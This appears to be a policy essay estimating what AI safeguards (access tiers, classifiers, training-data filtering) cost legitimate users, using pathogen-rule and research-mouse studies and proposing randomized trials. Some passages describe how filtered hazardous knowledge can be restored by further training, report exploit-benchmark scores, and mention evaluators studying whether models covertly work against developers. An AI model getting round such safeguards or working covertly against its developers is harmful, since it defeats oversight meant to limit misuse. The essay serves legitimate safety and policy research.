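At first sight the rules seem to have helped. After 2002, scientists published more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola, more new authors entered the field, and more institutions took part. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) adds that the mass exodus of American scientists some people had predicted didn't happen. But the government had also greatly increased funding for this research, and more money usually produces more papers. Dias and colleagues therefore divided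 the number of papers by the research money awarded:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

They summarized this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. They didn't adjust that figure for *Klebsiella*, whose papers also became more expensive although the rules didn't apply to it. If costs would have risen by the same factor for all three without the rules, the remaining increase is 5.7 / 1.5, or about 3.7 times, for anthrax and only about 1.5 times for Ebola. In *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a podcast for Scientific American, Graber reported that the *Klebsiella* figures stayed the same. If they had, this correction would be unnecessary.

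The Ebola result also depends on whether one compares absolute or percentage changes. Ebola research lost 8 papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost 9, so the absolute changes suggest that the rules did not harm Ebola research. Percentage changes are probably more suitable, because rising wages and prices reduce the number of papers per dollar by a percentage. But the Ebola result is weak evidence because it appears under only one of the two methods, and only the anthrax loss is clear under both.

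### Did the rules or the money raise the cost?

The rules and the extra money came at the same time, both in response to the attacks of 2001. *Klebsiella* research wasn't covered by the rules, but presumably it also didn't get most of the new money, so comparing it with anthrax research can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money.

A sudden increase in funding can by itself reduce the number of papers per dollar. Suppose a field receives $1 million a year and publishes 17 papers a year, each based on a grant awarded three years earlier. If funding jumps to $5 million a year, the field will still publish 17 papers a year for the next three years, or 3.4 per million dollars. That is close to the anthrax result, even though the example includes no new rules. A researcher can reduce this problem by matching papers to the grants that paid for them, or by following the field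 until the delay matters little.

Morse also objects that the type of research may have changed, that studies with monkeys or in high-security laboratories are expensive, and that universities had begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to research grants. The comparison with *Klebsiella* answers the salary objection fairly well, since *Klebsiella* researchers work at universities too. It doesn't answer the objection about monkeys and laboratories, because anthrax and Ebola research is much more likely to have those costs. Morse co-chaired the committee that drafted the framework for the 1996 law and so isn't a neutral critic, but these objections are reasonable, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

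Interviews provide the best evidence that the rules account for at least part of the increase, because a funding boom doesn't explain the researchers' complaints. In Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says that all the researchers she spoke to complained about paperwork. Some said that their work took twice as long, and that money for research went to guards, cameras and walls. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades.

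The interviews also give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the work takes twice as long, salaries per paper double and the cost of materials stays about the same, so the total cost per paper should at most double. A doubling could explain the whole increase for Ebola but not the 3.7-fold increase for anthrax. The rest must come from security spending, the funding surge or more expensive kinds of research.

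Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that getting clearance for the most secure laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to get into a lower-security laboratory for training. The Army adds its own requirements to the federal ones, so the two laws didn't cause all of that delay.

Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of what research is worth, because one paper might describe a vaccine that works in monkeys and another a minor variation on an old experiment. If the new money paid for fewer but more ambitious studies, the number of papers per dollar would fall even though society got more for its money. Dias and colleagues have no data on vaccines or treatments that could show whether this happened.

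Many new scientists began to work with live anthrax or Ebola after the laws passed, but a lot of them didn't stay. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. Beginners tend to publish less, which would raise the cost per paper. But turnover didn't rise among *Klebsiella* researchers, so the cause was specific to select agents. It could have been the paperwork, or generous funding that attracted people with little lasting interest in the subject.

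### The agreements on research mice

The mouse study avoids the funding problem because it compares research tools within one field. By the 1990s, DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a single organ or tissue.

DuPont's license required scientists to report their progress every year and limited how freely they could share mice with colleagues. It also gave the company a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came out of the research. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) reports that very few institutions signed. Some researchers got mice informally, risking a lawsuit. Breeding a new kind of mouse from scratch took at least 18 months.

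The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated an end to most of these restrictions. Academics could use Cre-lox mice from July 1998 and Oncomice from July 1999 under a simple, free license. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds and distributes research mice, supplied both.

These agreements did not affect two other kinds of mice, which Murray and colleagues used for comparison. Knockout mice lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had patented the method of making them but never enforced the patent. Spontaneous mice have natural mutations, so no patent covered them. The sample contained 212 mice that became easier to get and 2,426 comparison mice.

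Scientists usually introduce a new kind of mouse in a journal article, and later researchers who use the mouse cite that article. Murray and colleagues counted these citations for each year through 2006, more than 500,000 in total, and estimated the effect of the agreements with a version of difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model is

expected citations = article's usual level × effect of its age × effect of the calendar year × effect of the agreement

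The first three factors account for differences in popularity between articles, changes in interest as an article ages, and the growth of the whole field. The last factor is 1 for all comparison mice, and for the DuPont mice before the agreements.

The agreements raised citations to articles on DuPont mice by 21% relative to comparison articles of the same age. For example, if comparison articles went from 20 citations a year to 24, a DuPont mouse article that also started at 20 would reach about 29 (24 × 1.21). The effect grew from 15% through 2003 to 32% from 2004 to 2006. Aghion, one of the economists, later reported an overall increase of 30% in his slides *Économie de la science* (2016), based on a somewhat different sample.

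The two agreements also affected different kinds of research. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and their agreement increased citations in basic research journals by 78%. The Jackson Laboratory already distributed Oncomice, so the Oncomouse agreement mainly removed the legal risk of developing commercial products. Citations in applied journals rose by 56%, and those in basic journals didn't change significantly.

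### New researchers and new topics

According to Aghion's slides, citations of a particular mouse rose by 38% among senior authors who had never cited it before. The 14% rise among those who had cited it before wasn't statistically significant. Papers with keywords that were new for a particular mouse increased by 26%, while the number with only familiar keywords didn't change significantly. A cataloging service assigned the keywords, so authors couldn't make their work look more original by choosing unusual ones.

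Murray and colleagues emphasize that most of the additional citations came from new researchers. But new senior authors in their sample already accounted for about three times as many citations as returning ones, so three-quarters of the additional citations would have come from new authors even if both groups had grown by the same percentage. The difference between 38% and 14% is better evidence.

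That difference shrinks in one of the economists' checks, which allows citations of the DuPont mice to follow their own trend. After the agreements, the growth rate rose by about 5 percentage points a year for both new and returning authors. New authors also had a larger initial jump, 12% against 3%, but neither jump is statistically significant. The evidence that research increased overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that new authors were responsible for the increase.

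### Objections to the mouse study

Scientists had lobbied for easier access for years, so some may have postponed projects until an agreement came. Murray and colleagues reply that the lobbying had gone on without success since the early 1990s and the negotiations were largely private, so hardly anyone could have predicted the date or terms. Aghion's slides also show no significant difference in trend between the two groups of mice beforehand. But the 2008 draft mentions some early movement in the Oncomouse citations, so the Cre-lox agreement is the cleaner test.

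Cre-lox mice might also have become more popular without the agreement, because they are more precise than knockout mice. Their citations rose sharply only after 2001, three years after the agreement. Murray and colleagues attribute the delay to the time it takes to plan and publish new research. That is plausible, but other changes during those three years could also have caused the increase.

Citations, like papers, are a rough measure. A scientist can cite a mouse without using it, although interviews suggested that nearly all citations did involve use. Before the agreements, scientists with unlicensed mice might have left out the citation to avoid trouble, so some of the increase could reflect more honest reporting. Murray and colleagues consider it unlikely that thousands of scientists adjusted their citations this way.

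A more important limitation is that scientists who took up the DuPont mice may have given up other work. In the extreme case, every additional citation of a DuPont mouse replaced a citation of a comparison mouse. If all the mice were otherwise cited equally often, a 21% gain for 212 mice would mean that the 2,426 comparison mice lost only about 1.8% of their citations. The estimate for the DuPont mice would hardly change, but the total amount of research would not have grown. The only benefit would be that scientists had better tools for their questions.

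Easier access could also have discouraged people from creating new mice, since they would earn less from them. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no decline in the creation of new mice. The main danger of easier access to AI is misuse, which neither the mouse study nor the pathogen study measures.

### What AI access programs lack

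Both studies relied on public outcomes, a dated rule change, comparison subjects that the change didn't affect, and years of data. AI access programs have some of these:

| | Pathogen rules | Research mice | AI access programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outcomes | Papers and grants | Papers and citations | Some published software flaws, few results in biology |
| Dated rule change | 2001 and 2002 | July 1998 and July 1999 | Several in 2026, often together with new models or prices |
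| Unaffected comparison subjects | *Klebsiella* | Knockout and spontaneous mice | Partial, such as physicists when a biology classifier changes |
| Years of data | Yes | Up to eight years after the change | No, mostly months |

Dated changes are the easiest condition to meet. Anthropic revised its biology classifier on August 7 and launched its new security tiers on October 6. OpenAI's Daybreak also has dated changes, but the models in each tier have changed so often that a researcher would struggle to find stable periods before and after any one change. Glasswing has the largest reported outcomes, but members' own findings don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

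More time won't fully solve the lack of data. A mouse described in 1995 was still the same kind of mouse in 2006, so a slow effect had time to appear. But OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable general model within months. If an access tier takes three years to change what people work on, as the Cre-lox agreement may have, the model a study started with will be obsolete long before then.

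Another advantage of the older studies is that Dias and colleagues didn't need a list of approved laboratories, because anyone who reads a paper can see whether it concerns anthrax or *Klebsiella*. By contrast, readers often can't tell from a published software flaw whether the finder had access to Mythos, Fable or neither.

Researchers could copy this approach by comparing topics instead of users. For example, they could count papers in toxicology and in a similar field that the classifiers don't affect, before and after a safeguard changes. Self-selection into a tier can't distort this comparison, but the effect would probably be tiny. If 5% of toxicologists rely on the affected model and lighter safeguards raise their output by 20%, the field's output rises by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

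### People who never enter a field

The mouse study suggests that much of the research lost to a restriction may be work by people who never applied for access. In a hypothetical case, ending the restriction lets 20 licensed laboratories each go from five papers a year to five and a half, a total gain of 10. Another 60 laboratories that had never used the mouse each start publishing one paper a year with it. A study of the license holders would find the gain of 10 papers and miss the other 60, although some of those 60 would replace other work.

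A study of vetted AI users has the same limitation, because it includes only people who wanted access enough to apply. Adding standard users from the same profession only partly fixes this, since neither group includes people who would have taken up security research if a model had made it easier.

Even the mouse study covers only some of these people. Its "new" researchers were new to a particular mouse, and most were probably already running laboratories. A student who chose another career because the mice were too hard to get is missing from the data, having left no citations before or after 1998.

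The pathogen study has the same limitation. Its count of new authors doesn't show how many more people would have entered the field with the same funding and lighter rules. Scientists and officials told Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, that many institutions had limited the number of people in their select agent programs and cut back on visiting scientists to save on security checks. Some researchers had moved to unregulated topics, and some institutions had given up select agent work. Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to estimate how common this was, and found little or no quantitative data on the scientists and knowledge lost.

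AI access programs that require a track record may exclude newcomers in a similar way. A testing firm can enter Anthropic's Red Team tier with a recent credit for finding a software flaw, but a beginner who needs the model's help to find a first flaw has no such credit. The lower tiers for security work are easier to enter, but to use OpenAI's biology program, a student with a first research idea has to find an institution willing to apply.

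## Models trained without hazardous knowledge

On October 23, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had trained without much of the available material on cyberattacks. No access tier could restore that knowledge for trusted customers. When vetted and standard users share one set of weights, the model lacks the same knowledge for both, so comparing their output would measure the loss from that omission as zero.

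### Two parts of the total cost

For legitimate users, the cost of all safeguards together is

total cost = cost of missing knowledge + cost of blocked requests

Blocked requests here include refusals and fallbacks. Measuring the first part requires a second model that learned from the full data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security team would complete these numbers of jobs a month:

| | Nothing blocked | Some requests blocked |
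|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all data | 50 | 40 |
| Model trained on filtered data | 42 | 36 |

A standard user of the filtered model completes 36 jobs instead of 50, a total loss of 14. If the developer offers only the filtered model, a comparison of tiers covers only the bottom row. Even with perfectly matched teams, it measures a loss of 42 − 36 = 6 jobs. It misses the other 50 − 42 = 8, which are lost because the filtered model lacks knowledge.

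Filtering also makes the effect of classifiers look smaller. Blocking would prevent 10 jobs with the full model but prevents only 6 with the filtered one, which couldn't have answered some of the blocked requests anyway. In the extreme case, a developer removes everything a model could learn about malware, and switching off the malware classifier gains the team nothing. A comparison of tiers would then show no loss from safeguards, even though the team gets no help with malware in either tier.

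This problem probably affects the programs of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. None of these developers had published precise details of what it removed or how much, so the missing knowledge could be trivial or important.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had a particular reason to change the training data. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the classifiers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

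*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

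It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses on. The model was given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choice. Within three attempts, a version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test and that V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7%.

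The cuts left most of the new hacking skill in place. The score still rose 47.7 points from K3's level, compared with the 57.2 points it would have risen without the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so one likely reason is that K3.1 Pro could still draw on whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The 9.5-point gap measures only the effect of cutting material from the later training.

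The gap may also be due to chance. The four scores match 19, 17, 18 and 7 solved tasks out of 21, so the test may contain as few as 21 tasks. In that case, the model with the cuts solved two fewer tasks, and a model's score could easily vary by that much between runs.

Even a precise gap wouldn't measure what defenders lost. Writing exploits is only part of their work, although *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that exploit writing supports defense as well as attacks. A model that fails at the last step of an exploit may already have found everything a maintainer needs to patch the flaw. When the US standards agency NIST tested K3 on ExploitBench, it recorded which milestones the model reached toward a full exploit, but Moonshot's score counts only complete successes. On the other hand, the missing security material might matter more for tasks the test doesn't cover,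 such as reading attack logs.

Defenders can also make up for some of the loss by trying again. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% after three attempts would mean success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. A fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to 89%, and a fifth would raise it to 94%. Defenders would then use more computing time but lose very little output. Real tasks differ in difficulty, though, and the model may never solve some of them, however often it tries.

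A team that can run DeepSeek's model instead has an alternative that scores only 4.8 points below the uncut version of K3.1 Pro. How much the team loses depends on its next best option, as it does for people who leave Fable for another company's model.

How the filtering affected defenders depends on what Moonshot would have done without it. If Moonshot would have released the unfiltered version, defenders lost up to 9.5 points on this test. If it would have kept that version to itself, the filtered release gave people who need downloadable models a gain of nearly 48 points over K3. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That argument is about the benefit of releasing the model at all, so the gap between the two versions is not evidence for or against it.

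### Matched models with and without the data

Researchers have trained pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens.

To remove knowledge related to biological weapons, the researchers compiled a list of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it sent such documents to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

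They tested the models on questions about dual-use biology in two formats. In one, the model chose among four possible answers. In the other, it rated each answer without seeing the rest. Guessing would score 25% in both.

| | Dual-use biology, multiple choice | Dual-use biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
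| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on multiple choice, and nearly all of it in the other format. It hardly changed general performance. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. On the other three tests, it averages 59.2%, compared with 59.0% for the unfiltered model.

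These results suggest that filtering has very little downside for most users, but they don't show that this is true for biologists. The questions are harmless, and some cover things that legitimate researchers need to know. One is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into both dividing and nondividing cells, which would interest anyone who develops gene therapies. The lower score on dual-use biology therefore reflects a loss of useful knowledge for these researchers as well as protection against misuse.

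The filter also removed a lot of ordinary biology. The list of terms included "inactivated vaccine" and Taq polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA. In a test set where about a third of the documents met the researchers' definition of hazardous, only 44% of the documents the list flagged did. In ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer, the share would be lower. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much harmless text could hurt a model in ways that general tests don't detect.

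In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. After filtering, the largest scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. On medical text, it predicted the next word only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

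The filtered models would be nearly useless to a doctor. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The experiment also shows that a precise filter can preserve performance in neighboring subjects, at least when they are as distinct as medicine and the rest of biology. Stricter filters, which removed more text, lowered performance in all subjects.

Removing only the dangerous part of a subject may be harder than removing the whole subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. If so, the most protective filters are also the most likely to remove knowledge that legitimate specialists use.

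### What the matched pairs lack

Comparing matched pairs of models avoids self-selection, as benchmark comparisons of access tiers do. Because the paired models differ in their training data, the comparison also measures any performance lost by removing hazardous material from that data, which can't be measured by comparing tiers of a single model.

However, no professionals used these models for their work. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one could answer about half of the questions on the full dual-use benchmark, and they skipped the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so no virologist would rely on either model. A drop from 43% to 35% on multiple-choice questions can't be used to estimate how many experiments would be delayed or abandoned.

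The effect on a much stronger model could be larger or smaller. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on bigger models, but they tested none above 1.8 billion weights. They warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that a search tool supplies during use. Moonshot's pair of models is more than a thousand times larger, but its published results also come from a benchmark.

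### Restoring knowledge with documents or training

Missing knowledge also hinders users less when they can easily supply it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. A scientist who knows which paper contains the answer can therefore upload it and may lose only a few minutes.

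This test was easy because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. Real research often requires knowing which of a thousand papers matters, or noticing that two of them conflict. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. Those models were smaller and had a whole subject filtered out of their training data, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that giving a model documents can restore single facts more easily than an understanding of a field.

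O'Brien and colleagues propose turning this into an access tier. A company could give everyone the same filtered model but connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. If the company lifted no other safeguards for trusted users, comparing them with similar standard users would show how much of the missing knowledge a database can replace. The comparison would still miss anything the database couldn't restore.

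Further training could restore more of the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on another 305 million tokens from papers on the removed topics, and the models relearned the material slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines two of the models and argues that filtering alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

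The extra training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Getting good data is harder, since the collection of papers and test questions used in this experiment cost over $200,000 to make. A developer has an advantage because it still has the documents it filtered out. If those documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage of training, nearly 140 times as many as the researchers used to restore the knowledge.

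Security firms can download K3.1 Pro's weights, so they could also retrain it themselves, but training a model with nearly three trillion weights is expensive. Attackers with enough money could retrain it too. When a model stays on a company's servers, vetted users depend on the company to retrain it.

### An unfiltered model for vetted users

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a model trained on filtered data and give trusted users a fully capable one. They think the company could make the second model at a reasonable cost by training the first further on the dual-use material, rather than starting from scratch. It is unclear whether any developer already does this, partly because companies say little about their filtering.

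*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different way to get such a pair of models. During training, the developer steers hazardous knowledge into a designated part of the weights, which it can later remove. The developer could then give vetted users the complete model and everyone else the version without that part. The method also tolerates some labeling errors, because knowledge from hazardous text mislabeled as harmless can still end up partly in the designated weights.

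In the invented example, vetted users of the full model with nothing blocked would complete 50 jobs, and standard users of the filtered model would complete 36. If the two groups were otherwise alike, comparing them would show the full loss of 14 jobs, but not how much of it comes from missing knowledge. Measuring that would require some vetted users to work with the filtered model with nothing blocked, as the teams that complete 42 jobs do.

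A specialized model like GPT-5.6-Cyber can't replace the full model in this comparison, because its extra training may have taught it things that an ordinary model wouldn't have learned even without a filter. If a security team completed 60 jobs with the specialized model and would have completed 50 with an unfiltered general model, the additional 10 would be due to the specialized training, so standard users wouldn't have lost them to a safeguard.

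## How a program could be run as a fair test

A company could remove most of the selection bias in its access program by choosing at random whom it invites, whom it admits or when access begins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have proposed or piloted such a test in 2025 or 2026, but Oregon did something very similar with health insurance in 2008.

### A lottery for scarce places

In 2008, Oregon had enough money to add about 10,000 adults to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Almost 90,000 people signed up, so the state drew names. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) compared about 30,000 people whose names were drawn with about 45,000 whose names weren't.

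Winning only gave people the right to apply. Many never sent in the form or turned out not to qualify, and some losers got Medicaid in another way. Winners were therefore only 25.6 percentage points more likely than losers to have had Medicaid during the study. They were also 0.54 points more likely to have had a hospital stay. If winning affected hospital stays only through insurance, the people who got Medicaid because of the lottery account for the whole difference:

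effect of insurance = 0.54 / 25.6 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

About 6.7% of losers had a hospital stay, so insurance raised the rate by almost a third.

An AI company with more qualified applicants than places could do the same:

1. Check every application against the usual entry rules, and record each team's output over the past few months.
2. Sort the qualified teams by size and type of work, and draw a random order within each group.
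3. Admit teams from the top of each list until the places run out.
4. Compare the output of all teams that won a place with that of all teams that didn't, including winners that never switch their access on.
5. Divide the difference by the gap in the share of teams using lighter safeguards.

This estimates the effect of access on qualified applicants who use it. Sorting the teams first matters because a small draw could put most of the large firms in one group by luck. Each organization should also get only one entry. In Oregon, one winning name let the whole household apply, so people with relatives on the list had a better chance. The economists therefore had to compare households of the same size. A consultancy whose five offices apply separately would have the same advantage.

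Reviewing applications seems to be the bottleneck in Anthropic's Red Team tier, so a lottery held after review would come too late. The company could instead read applications in random order. Suppose 200 firms apply, and reviewers read the first 100 this month and approve 70, all of which use their access. A researcher would compare outcomes for the first 100 with those for the other 100, then divide the difference by 0.7 to estimate the effect of access. The comparison is fair even though the first 100 include 30 rejected firms, because the other 100 probably include about as many that reviewers will reject later.

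### Random start dates

A company that wants to admit every qualified team can still let chance decide when each one starts. In this invented example, 90 teams start in three equal groups, and the table gives the average number of confirmed exploits per team:

| | Start in January | Start in February | Start in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in January | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Output in February | 16 | 14 | 11 |

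In January, the first group is three exploits ahead of the teams still waiting. In February, the second group is three ahead of the last group, and the first group is five ahead. Access therefore adds about three exploits in a team's first month and five in its second, presumably because teams get better at using it.

These groups differ only by chance, unlike early and late approvals in Anthropic's existing queue. A new model released during the trial wouldn't favor any group, as long as the vetted teams got it on the same day as the others.

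Everyone has access from March on, which ends the comparison, so the design can't measure effects that take years to appear, such as people moving into a new field. As in the queue, teams may postpone exploit work until they have access, but the company could reduce this by announcing each date only a few days ahead.

### Random invitations

Lotteries and random start dates include only people who apply. To learn what access would do for the others, a company could invite some of them at random:

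1. List eligible organizations from a source that doesn't depend on their interest, such as a business register.
2. Pick half of them at random and offer them help with the application.
3. Let everyone else apply as usual.
4. Compare all invited organizations with all the others, and divide the difference in output by the difference in access.

If 15% of invited firms and 5% of the others end up with access, and the invited firms average 10.3 reports a month against 10.0 for the others, the effect of access is 0.3 / 0.10 = 3 reports a month. This figure applies to firms that joined only because they were invited, so it is more useful than results from early applicants for deciding whether to widen a program. The invitation must not help firms in any other way, though. If it included a free security course, the course might account for some of the three reports.

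The drawback is that detecting this effect reliably would take about 4,400 firms in each group, using the formula for biology labs and a standard deviation of five reports. If the invitations raised access by 40 percentage points instead of 10, about 270 firms in each group would be enough. Giving firms personal help with the form may therefore be more useful than inviting more firms.

### Random assignment of tasks

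The closest trial from 2025 tested AI tools in general, not safeguards. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers believed afterward that it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' error is a good reason not to rely on testimonials about time saved.

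A vetted team could do the same with OpenAI's Daybreak, which users of the coding app Codex can switch on or off. The team would list its jobs for the month and randomly choose which ones get lighter safeguards. Because each team is compared with itself, differences between teams matter much less and the test needs fewer teams. However, the estimate covers only the listed jobs, and teams would probably leave urgent contract work off the list.

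### A log-only classifier

A log-only classifier runs on vetted users' requests and records what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. It takes little extra work because the classifier already exists. It also captures the kinds of requests that standard users have stopped sending because they expect a block.

Evaluators should use the log to count affected tasks rather than flagged requests. Suppose a team works on 100 tasks and the classifier flags 60 requests, 40 of them in one long malware analysis and the other 20 spread across 11 other tasks. Under normal safeguards, the first flag would have stopped the malware analysis or handed it to a weaker model, so the other 39 flags in that task might never have occurred. The malware analysis therefore counts once, which makes 12 affected tasks in total.

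Even that count may be too high for standard users, who learn to word their requests carefully, which vetted users have no reason to do. The log also leaves out the model's own refusals, so the company has to count those separately.

A company can't tell from the log what the 12 tasks were worth. It could get a somewhat better idea by giving the same tasks to the fallback model and having experts grade both sets of results without knowing which model produced them. If the stronger model succeeded on nine and the fallback model on six, the team would have lost three successes per 100 tasks because of the classifier. But the team might have finished those three by hand or with another company's model, and only a trial with real users can show how often that happens.

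### What to decide in advance and what to publish

Before the first draw, the company should publish the entry rules, the number of places, the length of the trial and one main outcome, such as flaws patched within 90 days. Otherwise it could test many outcomes and report only the best. If access has no effect and a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Oregon economists archived their analysis plan before they looked at the winners' results. A company that doesn't want to reveal its main outcome early could publish a hash of the plan, as Anthropic does with its unpublished findings.

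Afterward, the company should report:

- how many organizations applied, qualified, got in and used their access
- the main outcome for each group, whatever it turns out to be
- how many teams dropped out of each group
- fallback rates by profession, not just an overall rate

The report should also include results that show no effect. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) found that Medicaid reduced depression but had no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. If it had reported only the first result, readers would have had far too favorable a view of Medicaid's effects.

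Grouped figures can protect participants if the groups are large enough, but a minimum size of, say, ten organizations isn't sufficient, because readers can subtract one total from another. If 40 members found 900 flaws and the 39 outside the power industry found 700, the one power company found 200. The company running the program would have to merge groups until readers couldn't work out any single member's figure this way.

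### Who could report the results

Outside evaluators would be more credible than the companies, and both companies brought some in during late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in their reports but can't veto them.

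Redactions can remove much of a report's evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions and say that Anthropic had redacted material. Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although earlier terms allowed it to veto the whole review. That review relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, so it probably contained less that was sensitive.

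Before an access trial starts, the evaluator and the company should agree on a list of grouped figures that the company can't redact, because the trial is of little use without its numbers.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying they will focus on alignment and safeguards for models "during training and internal use". Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehavior in a large training run, and Goodfire will examine models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. None of these assignments appears to cover what customers lose because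 of safeguards. METR's November report from its work at Anthropic was about AI speeding up AI research.

Some evaluators have already had access to models with and without safeguards, which a fair test would require. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June in its final form and in a "railfree" version. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers in cybersecurity and biology used models both with and without safeguards. These tests were meant to show how dangerous the models could be, but running ordinary professional tasks on both versions would show how much help users lose because of the safeguards. For a trial with real users, evaluators would also need application records and usage logs.

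The terms of the OpenAI pilots would make such a trial difficult:

- Transluce's staff have six weeks, which is too short for three monthly start dates. Apollo's four months might be enough.
- OpenAI may redact confidential information from both groups' reports. Apollo's terms don't allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a reviewer mentioned letting a favored applicant skip the queue, Apollo would need records to prove it.

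OpenAI's sample contract terms from 2025 contain another obstacle. Under one confidentiality clause, researchers can freely publish results from generally available models but need OpenAI's written approval to publish other results. They could therefore report how standard users fared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but would need approval to report how vetted users fared with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

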